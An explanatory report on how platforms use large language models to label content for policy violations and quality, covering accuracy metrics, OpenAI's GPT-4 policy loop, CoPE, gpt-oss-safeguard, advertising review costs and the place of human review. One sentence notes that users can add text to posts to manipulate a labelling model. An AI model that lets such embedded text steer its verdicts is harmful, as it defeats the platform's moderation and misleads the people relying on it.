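# Using large language models to label content quality and policy violations on online platforms, and the role of human review

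## What content labels are for and who makes them

Online platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, Pinterest and Google Search carry far more material than their staff can review, so they use labels to help manage it. A label is a recorded judgement about one item, such as that a photograph violates the nudity policy or that a search result is highly relevant. For years, these judgements came from people or from small statistical models trained on examples that people had judged. Many now come from large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language. This report uses "model labeller" for a large language model that takes an item and written instructions and returns a label.

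### Breaking a rule and being any good

Some labels record whether an item breaks a policy, meaning a platform's written rule about what content it allows. *How review teams work*, from Facebook and Instagram's owner Meta, gives an image containing adult nudity as an easy case, which a reviewer can usually settle by looking. Bullying is harder to judge because the same words can be an attack or a joke depending on how two people know each other. Similarly, whether a slur is hate speech or self-empowerment can depend on who uses it.

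Other labels record how good or useful an item is. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023) give the example of someone in Anaheim, California, who searches for "batman" and gets a result about the Turkish city of that name. Almost nobody searching from California wants that page, so it belongs at the bottom of a five-step scale from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets", even though it breaks no rule and may be accurate and well made. The grade depends on who is searching, since someone in Turkey might well need the same page. Quality measures usually have grades like these, whereas policy labels are mostly yes or no.

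### Four uses of a label

A platform can use labels to measure its overall performance. Facebook (2019) described labelling a sample of the content people see to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that went to content violating a given policy. The labels in such a sample don't cause posts to be removed, but errors in them can create a false trend. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how people labelled the sample. Search engines measure themselves in a similar way. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports that the company ran 719,326 search quality tests in 2023 with outside raters, whose ratings do not directly move any page up or down.

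Companies also use labels to test other labellers. A company keeps a gold set, a fixed collection of items that experts have labelled, and checks how often a reviewer or a model gives the same answers. A mistake in a gold set does more harm than one in an ordinary sample, because every labeller that judges the item correctly is marked wrong, and engineers who tune a model against the set will tune it towards the mistake. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Search researchers have scored competing systems against one judge's labels and then another's, and Stanford NLP Group's *Assessing relevance* reports that switching judges can change the scores considerably but has generally had little effect on which system wins. A flawed gold set may therefore still show which of two labellers is better without reliably showing whether the better one is good enough.

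Training requires many labels. The standard tool before large language models was a classifier, a smaller model that learns from labelled examples to predict one label. Ranking systems also learn from examples, and Google gives its search systems some of its raters' judgements for this purpose. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out that scattered errors do limited damage because they average out over many examples. If many annotators share a misunderstanding, however, the classifier learns it. Palla and colleagues add that platforms revise their guidelines but often cannot practically relabel old examples, so the training data may partly reflect outdated rules.

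The remaining use of labels is to decide whether a post stays up, loses reach or comes down, or whether an account is suspended. An error here affects a particular person, who loses a post that broke no rule or sees one that should have been removed, and averaging across many posts does not help that person. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put mistaken removals at about one in ten of all removals, and the same mistakes at fewer than one in 1,000 of all content produced. People produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, so even the second ratio would allow for hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. Neither figure covers harmful posts that stayed up.

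One label can serve several of these purposes. Meta chooses which posts its reviewers see partly so that their decisions improve its enforcement technology. A reviewer's mistake about one user's post can therefore also become a bad training example.

### The people and the classifiers

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) ranks the image-sharing platform's labellers in a pyramid, where lower levels are trusted less but produce more labels. At the top are the policy experts, who write each policy and have the final say on what it means. Below them are trained specialists, whose labels go into the gold set, and then leads, experienced reviewers who oversee the workforce at the base. That workforce, both human and automated, labels content at scale. Specialists are too few and too expensive to label everything, and the cheaper labels need to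 be checked against theirs.

Many reviewers are contract workers. Meta (2022) counted over 15,000 reviewers employed by partner companies, working at more than 20 sites and in over 50 languages. Reviewers need to know local slurs, celebrities and news, so Meta wants Spanish speakers from Mexico, not Spain, to review Mexican content. New reviewers spend at least 80 hours with a live instructor, according to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, and then practise on a copy of the review system. Once trained, each reviewer works through a queue of posts and can pass hard cases to specialists. Because some posts are graphic, Meta provides psychological support and tools to blur images and mute videos. Meta acknowledges in *Helping reviewers make the right calls* that two reviewers can still decide the same post differently where a policy is not specific enough. It audits a sample of decisions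 partly to find such gaps.

These workforces change in size. TikTok had 6,354 people moderating content in the European Union in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024) and 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026).

A separate workforce produces quality labels. In late 2023, Google worked with about 16,000 search raters, who were employed by outside vendors. Nearly half were in North America. Raters must pass a test on the guidelines, and Google instructs them to represent users in their locale and set aside their own opinions.

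Crowd workers have even less training. They take small labelling tasks through online marketplaces, usually for a fee per task. One worker's label is weak evidence, so whoever is paying tends to collect several labels per item and combine them. Tian and colleagues mention statistical methods that weight each labeller by reliability and can estimate how many non-expert votes are worth one expert judgement.

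Automated systems do most of the enforcement by volume. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. That figure can only cover violations that TikTok found. TikTok said that checks had confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as correct. In the pipeline that Palla and colleagues call traditional, policy staff write guidelines, annotators apply them to examples, and engineers train a classifier on the results. The classifier learns only from the annotators' decisions, not from the policy itself, so a change to the rule requires new annotation and training. A model labeller can take the policy as part of its instructions, called the policy prompt, so it doesn't need those annotated examples for training, though somebody's labels are still needed to check its output.

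### How to tell whether a labeller is accurate

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 posts and found 50 that violate a nudity policy. To be tested, a human or machine labeller reads the same posts without seeing the expert labels and marks 60 as violating.

| | Experts: violating | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller: violating | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Labeller: harmless | 10 | 930 | 940 |
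| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two agree on 970 posts, or 97%. But a labeller who passed every post without reading it would still agree with the experts 95% of the time. Because raw agreement is nearly useless when violations are rare, people in this field use other measures.

- **Precision** is the share of items labelled as violating that really violate: 40 / 60, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of violating items that the labeller catches: 40 / 50, or 80%.
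- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless items wrongly labelled as violating: 20 / 950, or 2.1%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73.

Precision and recall usually trade off against each other. A labeller can always reach 100% recall by flagging everything. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge make the same point about search engines that return every document. In the table above, flagging everything would give a precision of 5%. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be a misleading 52.5%, but the harmonic mean would be under 10%, because it stays close to the lower number.

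The same 20 mistakes make up a third of everything the labeller flagged and about one in fifty of the harmless posts. Both figures are correct, so it helps to know which one a company has published. Meta publishes precision, which its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. According to Meta's *Precision*, people relabel samples of the content the company has acted on, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties, and they make mistakes too.

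Precision also depends on how common violations are. If only 5 of the 1,000 posts violate the policy and the labeller is as good as before, it catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 21 of the 995 harmless posts, so precision drops from 67% to 16%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case from measurement at Pinterest. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% is enough to make about half of the measured violations false. When violations are rare, a low false positive rate therefore matters more than high recall for accurate measurement, though recall could easily matter more in a decision about a single dangerous post.

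Cohen's kappa, written κ, takes a different approach and corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both parties labelled at random, each at their own usual rate. The labeller marks 6% of posts as violating and the experts 5%. By chance they would both choose "violating" on 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003 of the posts and "harmless" on 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893, so pₑ is 0.896. Kappa is then (0.970 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.71. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the labeller who passes everything unread gets 0. By a common rule of thumb, which the Stanford NLP Group repeats, values above 0.8 are good, 0.67 to 0.8 is fair, and anything lower is a dubious basis for an evaluation. Agreement between human judges of search relevance is normally in the fair range. For quality labels with several grades, a weighted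 version of kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

Kappa can also be misleading when violations are rare. In the example with only 5 violating posts, raw agreement rises slightly to 97.8% but kappa falls to 0.26, although the labeller has not changed. The statistics paper *Measuring agreement among several raters* discusses this as the "kappa paradox". A kappa value is hard to interpret without knowing how common violations were in the set.

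Labellers can agree with one another and still be wrong, so Tian and colleagues measure agreement and correctness separately. If reviewers disagree with one another, the policy may be ambiguous or the training may have failed. If they agree with one another but differ from the experts, they have probably misread the policy in the same way, and the remedy is to retrain everyone on that point.

### What practitioners expected in 2024

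Some of the people who run ranking systems considered early on whether generative AI, which includes large language models, could take over this work. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms, three universities and an institute. Most of the day was spent on other signals that platforms use to rank content, but generative AI was among the topics attendees chose for a one-hour open session. The paper calls this discussion "much more speculative" than the rest and gives no public evidence for its proposition about generative AI, though it does for most of its other propositions.

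Some participants thought generative AI might help measure content quality, especially where people had traditionally labelled items by hand. This included policy violations, since the paper's definition of a quality metric covers scores for nudity and spam. Participants agreed that the technology would probably be cheaper and faster and might let platforms monitor more of their content. They did not agree on how to use it, and they left open whether people would have to stay involved in individual moderation decisions. Platforms have since used models to label content for measurement, ranking and enforcement, and their published results answer part of that question.

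## OpenAI's GPT-4 workflow and models that apply a written policy

Political scientists produced some of the first evidence that a general-purpose model could do the work of paid labellers. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) used 6,183 tweets and news articles that trained students had labelled. They gave the same written instructions to crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and to gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The tasks were to judge whether a text was relevant to a subject, what topic it covered, what position it took on a US internet law and how it framed the issue.

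The researchers treated a label as correct when two students had agreed on it. By that standard, the model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, though its accuracy on the yes-or-no relevance tasks ranged from 59% to 83%. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the crowd price. Two crowd workers gave the same label 56% of the time and two students 79%, while two runs of the model matched 91% of the time, or 97% with its randomness turned down. However, running one model twice is more like asking one person twice than asking two people independently. Many of the tweets were about content moderation, but none of the tasks involved judging whether a post broke a rule.

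### The GPT-4 policy loop

OpenAI took up that question in August 2023 with GPT-4, a more capable model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) sets out a procedure for writing a policy and testing it at the same time:

1. Policy experts write a policy, choose a small number of examples and label them. These become the gold set.
2. GPT-4 receives the policy and labels the same examples without the experts' answers.
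3. The experts look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its labels, and clarify the policy where its wording was ambiguous.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they are satisfied with the policy.

Engineers can then use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model, which is cheaper to run on large amounts of content.

Suppose a neighbourhood forum has the rule "Do not sell prescription medicines", and its experts label 20 posts. In the first round, GPT-4's labels match the experts' on 16. The table shows the four disputed posts and one that was never in dispute.

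| Post | Experts | GPT-4, round 1 | GPT-4, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leftover amoxicillin, £10" | Violating | Violating | Violating |
| "Two spare insulin pens, free to anyone who needs them" | Violating | Harmless | Violating |
| "Will swap sleeping pills for painkillers" | Violating | Harmless | Violating |
| "The pharmacy on Mill Road has the weight-loss jabs again, £150" | Harmless | Violating | Harmless |
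| "My inhaler ran out, does anyone have a spare?" | Violating | Harmless | Harmless |

GPT-4's explanation, when requested, is that no money changes hands in the gift or the swap, and that the pharmacy post advertises a sale. These are fair readings of the rule. The experts were worried about people taking medicines without supervision, but their rule was about money, so they change it to "Do not offer prescription medicines for sale, swap or free. You may say which licensed pharmacy stocks a medicine."

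In the second round, GPT-4 agrees with the experts on 19 of the 20 posts. The exception is the request for an inhaler, which the new rule doesn't cover because it only mentions offers. The experts could add requests to the rule, but they don't want to punish someone who has run out of an inhaler, so they correct their own label instead. GPT-4 and the experts now agree on all 20 posts, but the experts wrote the second version of the rule to fit these posts, so they need new examples to find out how it will work on others.

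OpenAI said this process cuts the time needed to develop and customise a policy from months to hours. The model's part takes little time, but Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the pace still depends on how long people need to write, evaluate and trial the new instructions.

OpenAI also published a chart comparing GPT-4 with human reviewers on categories such as threatening hate speech and graphic violence. According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained reviewers and worse than experienced, well-trained ones. The article concluded that companies wanting the best moderation should pay to hire and retain knowledgeable staff. The chart offered more support for using GPT-4 to replace lightly trained reviewers than to replace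 experienced ones.

### Changing the text instead of the training data

The larger change was that a platform could apply a rewritten rule without collecting new labels and retraining a classifier. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later headed trust and safety at OpenAI, described the retraining process in a talk that Iyer (2024) published as *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*. Reviewers first have to learn the new rule and then label thousands or tens of thousands of examples, so the classifier often lags behind the platform's official policy. With a model labeller, the forum in the example could paste its new rule into the policy prompt and apply it to the next post.

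Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this arrangement "policy-as-prompt". They say its drawback is that the policy prompt has to convey every nuance by itself, because there is no large training set to average out misreadings. They also fear that companies will come to prefer rules that models handle well over rules that suit their users.

Running a model like GPT-4 on every post was also expensive, so Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led civic integrity work at Meta, set out to build a smaller one. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 9 billion parameters, which they put at about 1% of the size of the leading models. It takes any written policy and a post, and returns 1 if the post meets the policy's criteria or 0 if it doesn't.

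The team trained the model on policies that contradict one another. For each kind of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some kinds, they also made small variations, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. The same post could violate one policy and comply with another. A model that had only learned what offensive posts tend to look like would often be wrong, so the model had to follow the policy text to do well.

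Using a model to apply a written policy only works if the policy gives one clear answer per post. To find vague wording, the team had one language model paraphrase a policy, then had a GPT-4-based tool label the same posts under both versions. People read only the posts whose labels differed and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. OpenAI's loop is similar, but it looks for disagreements between a person and a model instead of between two wordings of the policy.

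CoPE scored an F1 of 91% on hate speech against 87% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the two tied at 88% on self-harm. On harassment, CoPE's score fell to 73% and GPT-4o's to 30%, with GPT-4o catching only 17% of violating posts. Those tests used the CoPE team's own policies and labels. On an outside hate speech dataset, the two models tied at 84%. The team trained and tested CoPE only in English.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) announced two models that anyone can download and run with their own policy. Unlike CoPE, they write out their reasoning before giving a conclusion. They are public versions of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching experts' labels.

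OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model had to apply several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger public model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, got 46.3% of items right, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. On an easier task, using a public moderation dataset, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an F1 of 82.9% and GPT-5 had 79.8%.

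The same report gives two reasons to keep classifiers. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and the reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on all content. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers in some areas to select content for Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power in some of its launches. For a rule that rarely changes and has plenty of good labels, a classifier may remain the better choice. Still, *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used service for scoring toxic comments, as part of a broader move to language models.

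Chakrabarti and Willner's company, Zentropi, released a successor to CoPE in May 2026. *CoPE-B-A4B* reports that the new model averaged an F1 of 0.81 on Zentropi's own tests across seven kinds of harm, against 0.78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. The overall gain over the first CoPE, which scored 0.80, was small, and the score on sexual content fell from 0.95 to 0.81. Zentropi says a better-matched policy can fix that drop, and advises customers to re-optimise policies they had tuned for the old model.

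Independent checks on such figures are scarce. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, reports that practitioners lack reliable benchmarks for these models, and that benchmarking is harder when every customer has a different policy.

In an independent test, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its published categories and gave the policy to several recent models. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had 0.41, and Bluesky's own moderation system had 0.22. Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts but caught only 12% of violating ones. Gemini caught 67%, but 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts were violating, so a single post changes recall by almost four percentage points, and small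 differences between models mean little.

The models flagged far too much when they had only the names and short definitions of the categories. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers used those of Hive, a supplier that automates some of Bluesky's labels. When the researchers gave the models past decisions instead of rules, Gemini scored 0.59, nearly the same as with rules, but the leading models took about three times as long and cost about three times as much.

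### Are models more consistent than people?

Willner argues for models mainly on grounds of consistency. He said that at Facebook, 12 full-time employees with a year's experience separately sorted images by whether the company should report them as child sexual abuse material, and they agreed about 40% of the time. When Facebook first outsourced nudity review to India, reviewers told to remove anything "sexually explicit" took down photos of people kissing and holding hands.

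Willner said that reviewers read a policy a few times and then work from a rough memory of it. They can't consult a hundred-page document for each of a thousand decisions a day, and many leave once they know the job. At Airbnb, where he also worked, outsourced trust and safety staff stayed for about nine months on average. A model can process the whole policy for every post. Willner said that within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4, he and a couple of engineers had it matching his decisions more than 90% of the time.

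Willner has a commercial interest in this argument because Zentropi offers its models as a hosted service and requires a commercial licence for *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, the version that also handles images. His two figures are also not comparable, since the 40% is agreement among a dozen people and the 90% is one model's agreement with one of the people who set it up. A fair comparison would have people and models label the same posts under the same policy. OpenAI's chart came closer to that, and it showed well-trained people ahead.

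Consistency can also make errors worse, because a model's misunderstanding of a rule can affect every similar post on the platform rather than one reviewer's queue. Willner replies that a model's biases at least stay the same long enough for engineers to study and correct them, while a workforce with high turnover keeps acquiring new ones.

A model's accuracy in applying the same instructions can change when the model is updated. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, gave identical prompts and comments to two versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had released three and a half months apart. Median recall fell from 63% to 40%, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. Such a change in a labeller's accuracy over time is called drift. A platform that had tested the first version and then switched to the second would have missed many more violations under the same policy.

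The study's main experiment covered 95 communities on Reddit, where volunteer moderators enforce each community's own rules. For each community, the researchers sampled 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up, and had GPT-3.5 judge them against the community's rules. On r/movies, the model's accuracy was 82% and its precision was 95%. Its median accuracy across the communities was 64%, and on r/askscience its accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Moderators in expert communities like r/askscience often rely on knowledge that is in neither the comment nor the rules.

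The r/movies precision is also inflated, because removed comments made up half the sample. If only 2% of comments broke a rule and the model's error rates stayed the same, fewer than a third of the comments it flagged would be real violations. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models interpret comments, but even a better model would lack any context that the prompt leaves out.

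Just Security also objected that although models can spare platform reviewers some disturbing material, developers have needed people to label such material to make the models safe. It cited a report in *TIME* that OpenAI had used workers at an outsourcing firm in Kenya to label texts that included descriptions of child abuse and torture. Its other objection was that cheap, accurate labelling would help governments censor their critics, a danger that Willner acknowledges.

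Just Security saw an advantage in a model's ability to explain why it removed a post, which most platforms do badly. These explanations also need checking. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy the model was given. Willner calls such explanations "reason-shaped" and values them mostly for debugging, because editing the policy in response to them changes the model's decisions.

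### Sensitivity to wording

A model that labels content should change its answer when a rule's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. Research has found that models can fail in both ways.

Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, several versions of one policy that differed in phrasing but had nearly the same meaning. The model used each version to label 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists. It was most accurate with a version that had bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. Its accuracy was about 79% with both a version that had altered punctuation and one that had shorter sentences, but it labeled some requests differently under the two. A platform that tracked only overall accuracy would miss this difference, even though it would change the decisions some users get. Palla and colleagues recommend testing many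 phrasings before choosing one, and recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

Some small models are far more erratic. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in one benchmark. Rewording the instruction cut that to 49%, and swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut it to 33%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged between 16% and 24% across the same variations. In the Bluesky study, 95–96% of labels stayed the same when the researchers gave the models more of the policy text. This suggests newer models are steadier, although the study varied only the amount of text, not its phrasing.

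Models can also fail to adjust when a policy changes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on requests that people might send to a chatbot. Explaining recent slang and events to the models raised their average F1 by 0.06, but when the definition of "unsafe" was changed, they mostly kept to the one they had acquired in training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly found that models often recognised risky content in images but did not consistently change their verdict when a different policy applied to the same image. Larger models did better but still had this problem.

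A good score on a conventional policy may therefore partly reflect judgments the model had learned before it was given the policy. A forum that allows people to swap medicines would need to test that rule, because a model might keep flagging swaps even when the prompt permits them. CoPE addresses this weakness by training on contradictory policies. Safety training on a fixed list of harms can make the weakness worse. On the random Bluesky posts, Meta's specialised Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap.

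*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that relies on past cases instead of the policy's wording. It finds cases similar to a new post and decides the outcome by a vote among their labels. When the policy changes, staff relabel the past cases instead of editing a prompt. This approach avoids sensitivity to phrasing but brings back some of the labelling work that policy prompts were meant to remove.

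Neumann and colleagues doubt that better prompts are enough. A platform's instructions rank below those of the company that developed the model, and users can add text to their posts to manipulate the model. They also argue that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision that a user wants to contest, so it should only help people decide. Zentropi advises against using its model for high-stakes moderation decisions without human review.

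## The cost of a label in advertising review

Advertising is one of the few areas where companies have published enough figures to compare the costs of human and model review. Labellers check whether ads break a platform's rules and whether the videos and pages where ads might appear are suitable for the advertiser. The industry calls this second check brand safety. A news video about a war may break no rules, but an airline might still not want its ad next to it.

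### Six models against professional reviewers

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on brand safety. The researchers all worked for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services and so has a commercial interest in the result. They collected 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The last category matters to alcohol and drug companies, which in some cases are legally barred from advertising to children. About a third of the videos were in English, and the rest in Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and other languages. Of the 1,500 videos, 823 belonged in the category they were tested for.

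The reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video. The models received the same footage, along with the title, description, thumbnail and a transcript of the speech. Google's Gemini models received the video file, while the others received still frames from each shot. Each model answered yes-or-no questions such as "does the video feature alcohol?", and any yes put the video in the category.

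| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 | 3.8 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 | 1.8 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 | 1.9 cents |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 | 1.7 cents |
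| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 | 31 cents |

The reviewers cost 39 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, the cheapest model, but only about twice as much as GPT-4o or Llama. The Register's *Humans make better content cops than AI, but cost 40x more* (2025) gave the larger gap as "almost 40x". Llama is free to download but needs a powerful machine to run. The team ran it on its own hardware and priced the running time at Google's rental rate for a similar machine, which made Llama the most expensive of the six models. GPT-4o cost 17 times as much as GPT-4o-mini but scored slightly lower on accuracy. Dobi and colleagues report that model labels cut Pinterest's labelling costs more than tenfold.

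Most of the models' cost came from processing pictures. Without pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite could have labelled all 1,500 videos for about 38 cents instead of $27.70, but its F1 would have been 0.86 instead of 0.91. The extra $27 hardly matters for a set this small, but at the same rate, including pictures would add about $18 million to the cost of labelling a billion videos.

The human score is probably slightly too high because the reviewers were graded against their own labels, except where a senior colleague who checked a sample had corrected them. Any mistake outside that sample was treated as correct and counted against every model that got the video right. In one case that the senior colleague caught, a reviewer had approved a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, which all six models had correctly placed under death and injury.

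The models often made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. All six labelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, which the researchers attributed to the word "addiction" and to weaker understanding of Japanese. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama made the same mistake with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer". The Gemini models labelled adult material about sex toys as children's content, and all six models failed to recognise a children's story told by someone in a furry costume. A vote among the six would not have corrected the caffeine or costume mistakes. The models generally did worse on videos in languages other than English.

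Jon Morra, Zefr's chief AI officer and one of the researchers, told The Register that combining people and models was the most effective and economical approach. Brand-safety companies typically work this way already. The gap in F1 supports his claim for early 2025, but newer models have since replaced all six.

The three categories were also easier to judge than many advertising rules. In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on ads from a short-video platform, where violations included exaggerated promises of income and speech that did not match the subtitles. InternVL3-14B, a general-purpose open model, caught 95% of the violating ads, but more than half of the ads it flagged were compliant. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another general-purpose open model, missed 42% of the violating ads, though 83% of the ads it flagged were violations. Because of such results, the team, most of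 whom worked at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, trained its own specialised model.

### How Google avoided labelling every image

Google faced the cost problem on a much larger scale. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* that running a large model on every image ad would take an impractical amount of computing power. Collecting enough human labels to train a smaller model was also expensive. They built a system that sent a small share of the images to a large model and reused its answers. They tested it on the "Non-Family Safe" policy, which restricts nudity, sexually suggestive images and sexual merchandise.

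1. **Select suspicious candidates.** The system picks images that resemble known violations, images from accounts with a history of violations, and some images that an older model scores as risky. To measure resemblance, it turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats two images as similar if their embeddings are close enough.
2. **Remove duplicates.** It drops images that the large model has already reviewed, repeated images within the new batch, and images no longer in use.
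3. **Sample for diversity.** It groups similar images and chooses representatives, so that the model doesn't spend its time on many versions of one picture.
4. **Label.** The large model receives each chosen image with a question such as "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?" Policy experts tried several wordings on a small labelled set. Engineers then added a "soft prompt", a short sequence of numbers tuned on labelled examples to push the model towards correct answers.
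5. **Copy the labels.** The system gives the same label to near-identical images from past ads, and to new ones as they arrive.
6. **Feed the results back.** All the labelled images, including those with copied labels, become known examples for step 1 of the next round.

The team ran this on 400 million images from 30 days of advertising. Less than 0.1% of them, or about 400,000, went to the large model. Copying labels then doubled the number of ads labelled as violating. The system labelled roughly twice as many images as an existing model of an older type, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated this policy.

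The selection step limits what the system can catch. A violating image that resembles nothing known, comes from a clean account and gets a low score from the older model will never reach the large model, so improving the large model would not help catch it.

### Copying a label copies its mistakes

Suppose a swimwear shop uses one photograph in 300 ads, with different borders and sizes. If the large model wrongly labels the photograph as sexually suggestive, the system can block all 300.

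This can make a system much less accurate than its model. Suppose the model flags 100 images and is right about 99. If each of those 99 appears in one ad and the mistaken one is the swimwear photograph, which appears in 300 harmless ads, the system blocks 399 ads. The model's precision is 99%, but only about a quarter of the blocked ads broke the policy. When the number of copies is unrelated to whether a label is right, the share of mistakes stays about the same on average, but the mistakes are still concentrated among a few advertisers.

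Copying labels can also introduce new mistakes. Two images may be nearly identical except for the part that determines the label, as when one has been cropped to remove nudity. Engineers can require a closer match before the system copies a label, but the system will then also copy fewer correct labels.

The feedback step can spread an error further. The swimwear photograph is now a known violation, so the next round looks for similar photographs, and the same model with the same prompt may well repeat its mistake on them. The duplicate check also stops the original from going back to the model, so the error remains until someone notices it, perhaps because the shop appeals.

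But copying labels also makes human checks cheaper per ad. At the 65 cents per video that Zefr paid, checking the label on the swimwear photograph would cost about a fifth of a cent for each ad it affects. A company with a limited budget for checks could therefore start with the labels it has copied most often.

Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) explained in *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* that bad advertisers submit many similar ads in the hope that some will get through. Copying labels between near-identical ads also helps Google by making this harder.

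Wallace and colleagues were mainly trying to stop Google from flagging honest advertisers. Their system gave a model a profile of the whole advertiser, built from its ads, website and targeting, and asked whether the advertiser was likely to violate the Non-Family Safe policy. Running this on every advertiser was "prohibitively expensive", so they ran it only on those whose ads the older classifiers seemed to flag too often. On a small set of advertisers that people had reviewed, the model's accuracy was 95%. It labelled 95% of the good advertisers as good, and 97% of the advertisers it labelled good were good. The 3% it wrongly labelled good matter more than they would in a test of single ads, because one advertiser can have thousands of ads.

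### What Google has reported since

By 2026 Google was describing models as a routine part of ad review. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* reports that the company's systems caught over 99% of violating ads in 2025 before anyone saw them. Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads that year and suspended 24.9 million accounts. By the end of 2025 it was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, a common type of text ad, as soon as advertisers submitted them. Google did not say whether a large model read each one. It said the time saved let its experts concentrate on complex work that needs human judgement.

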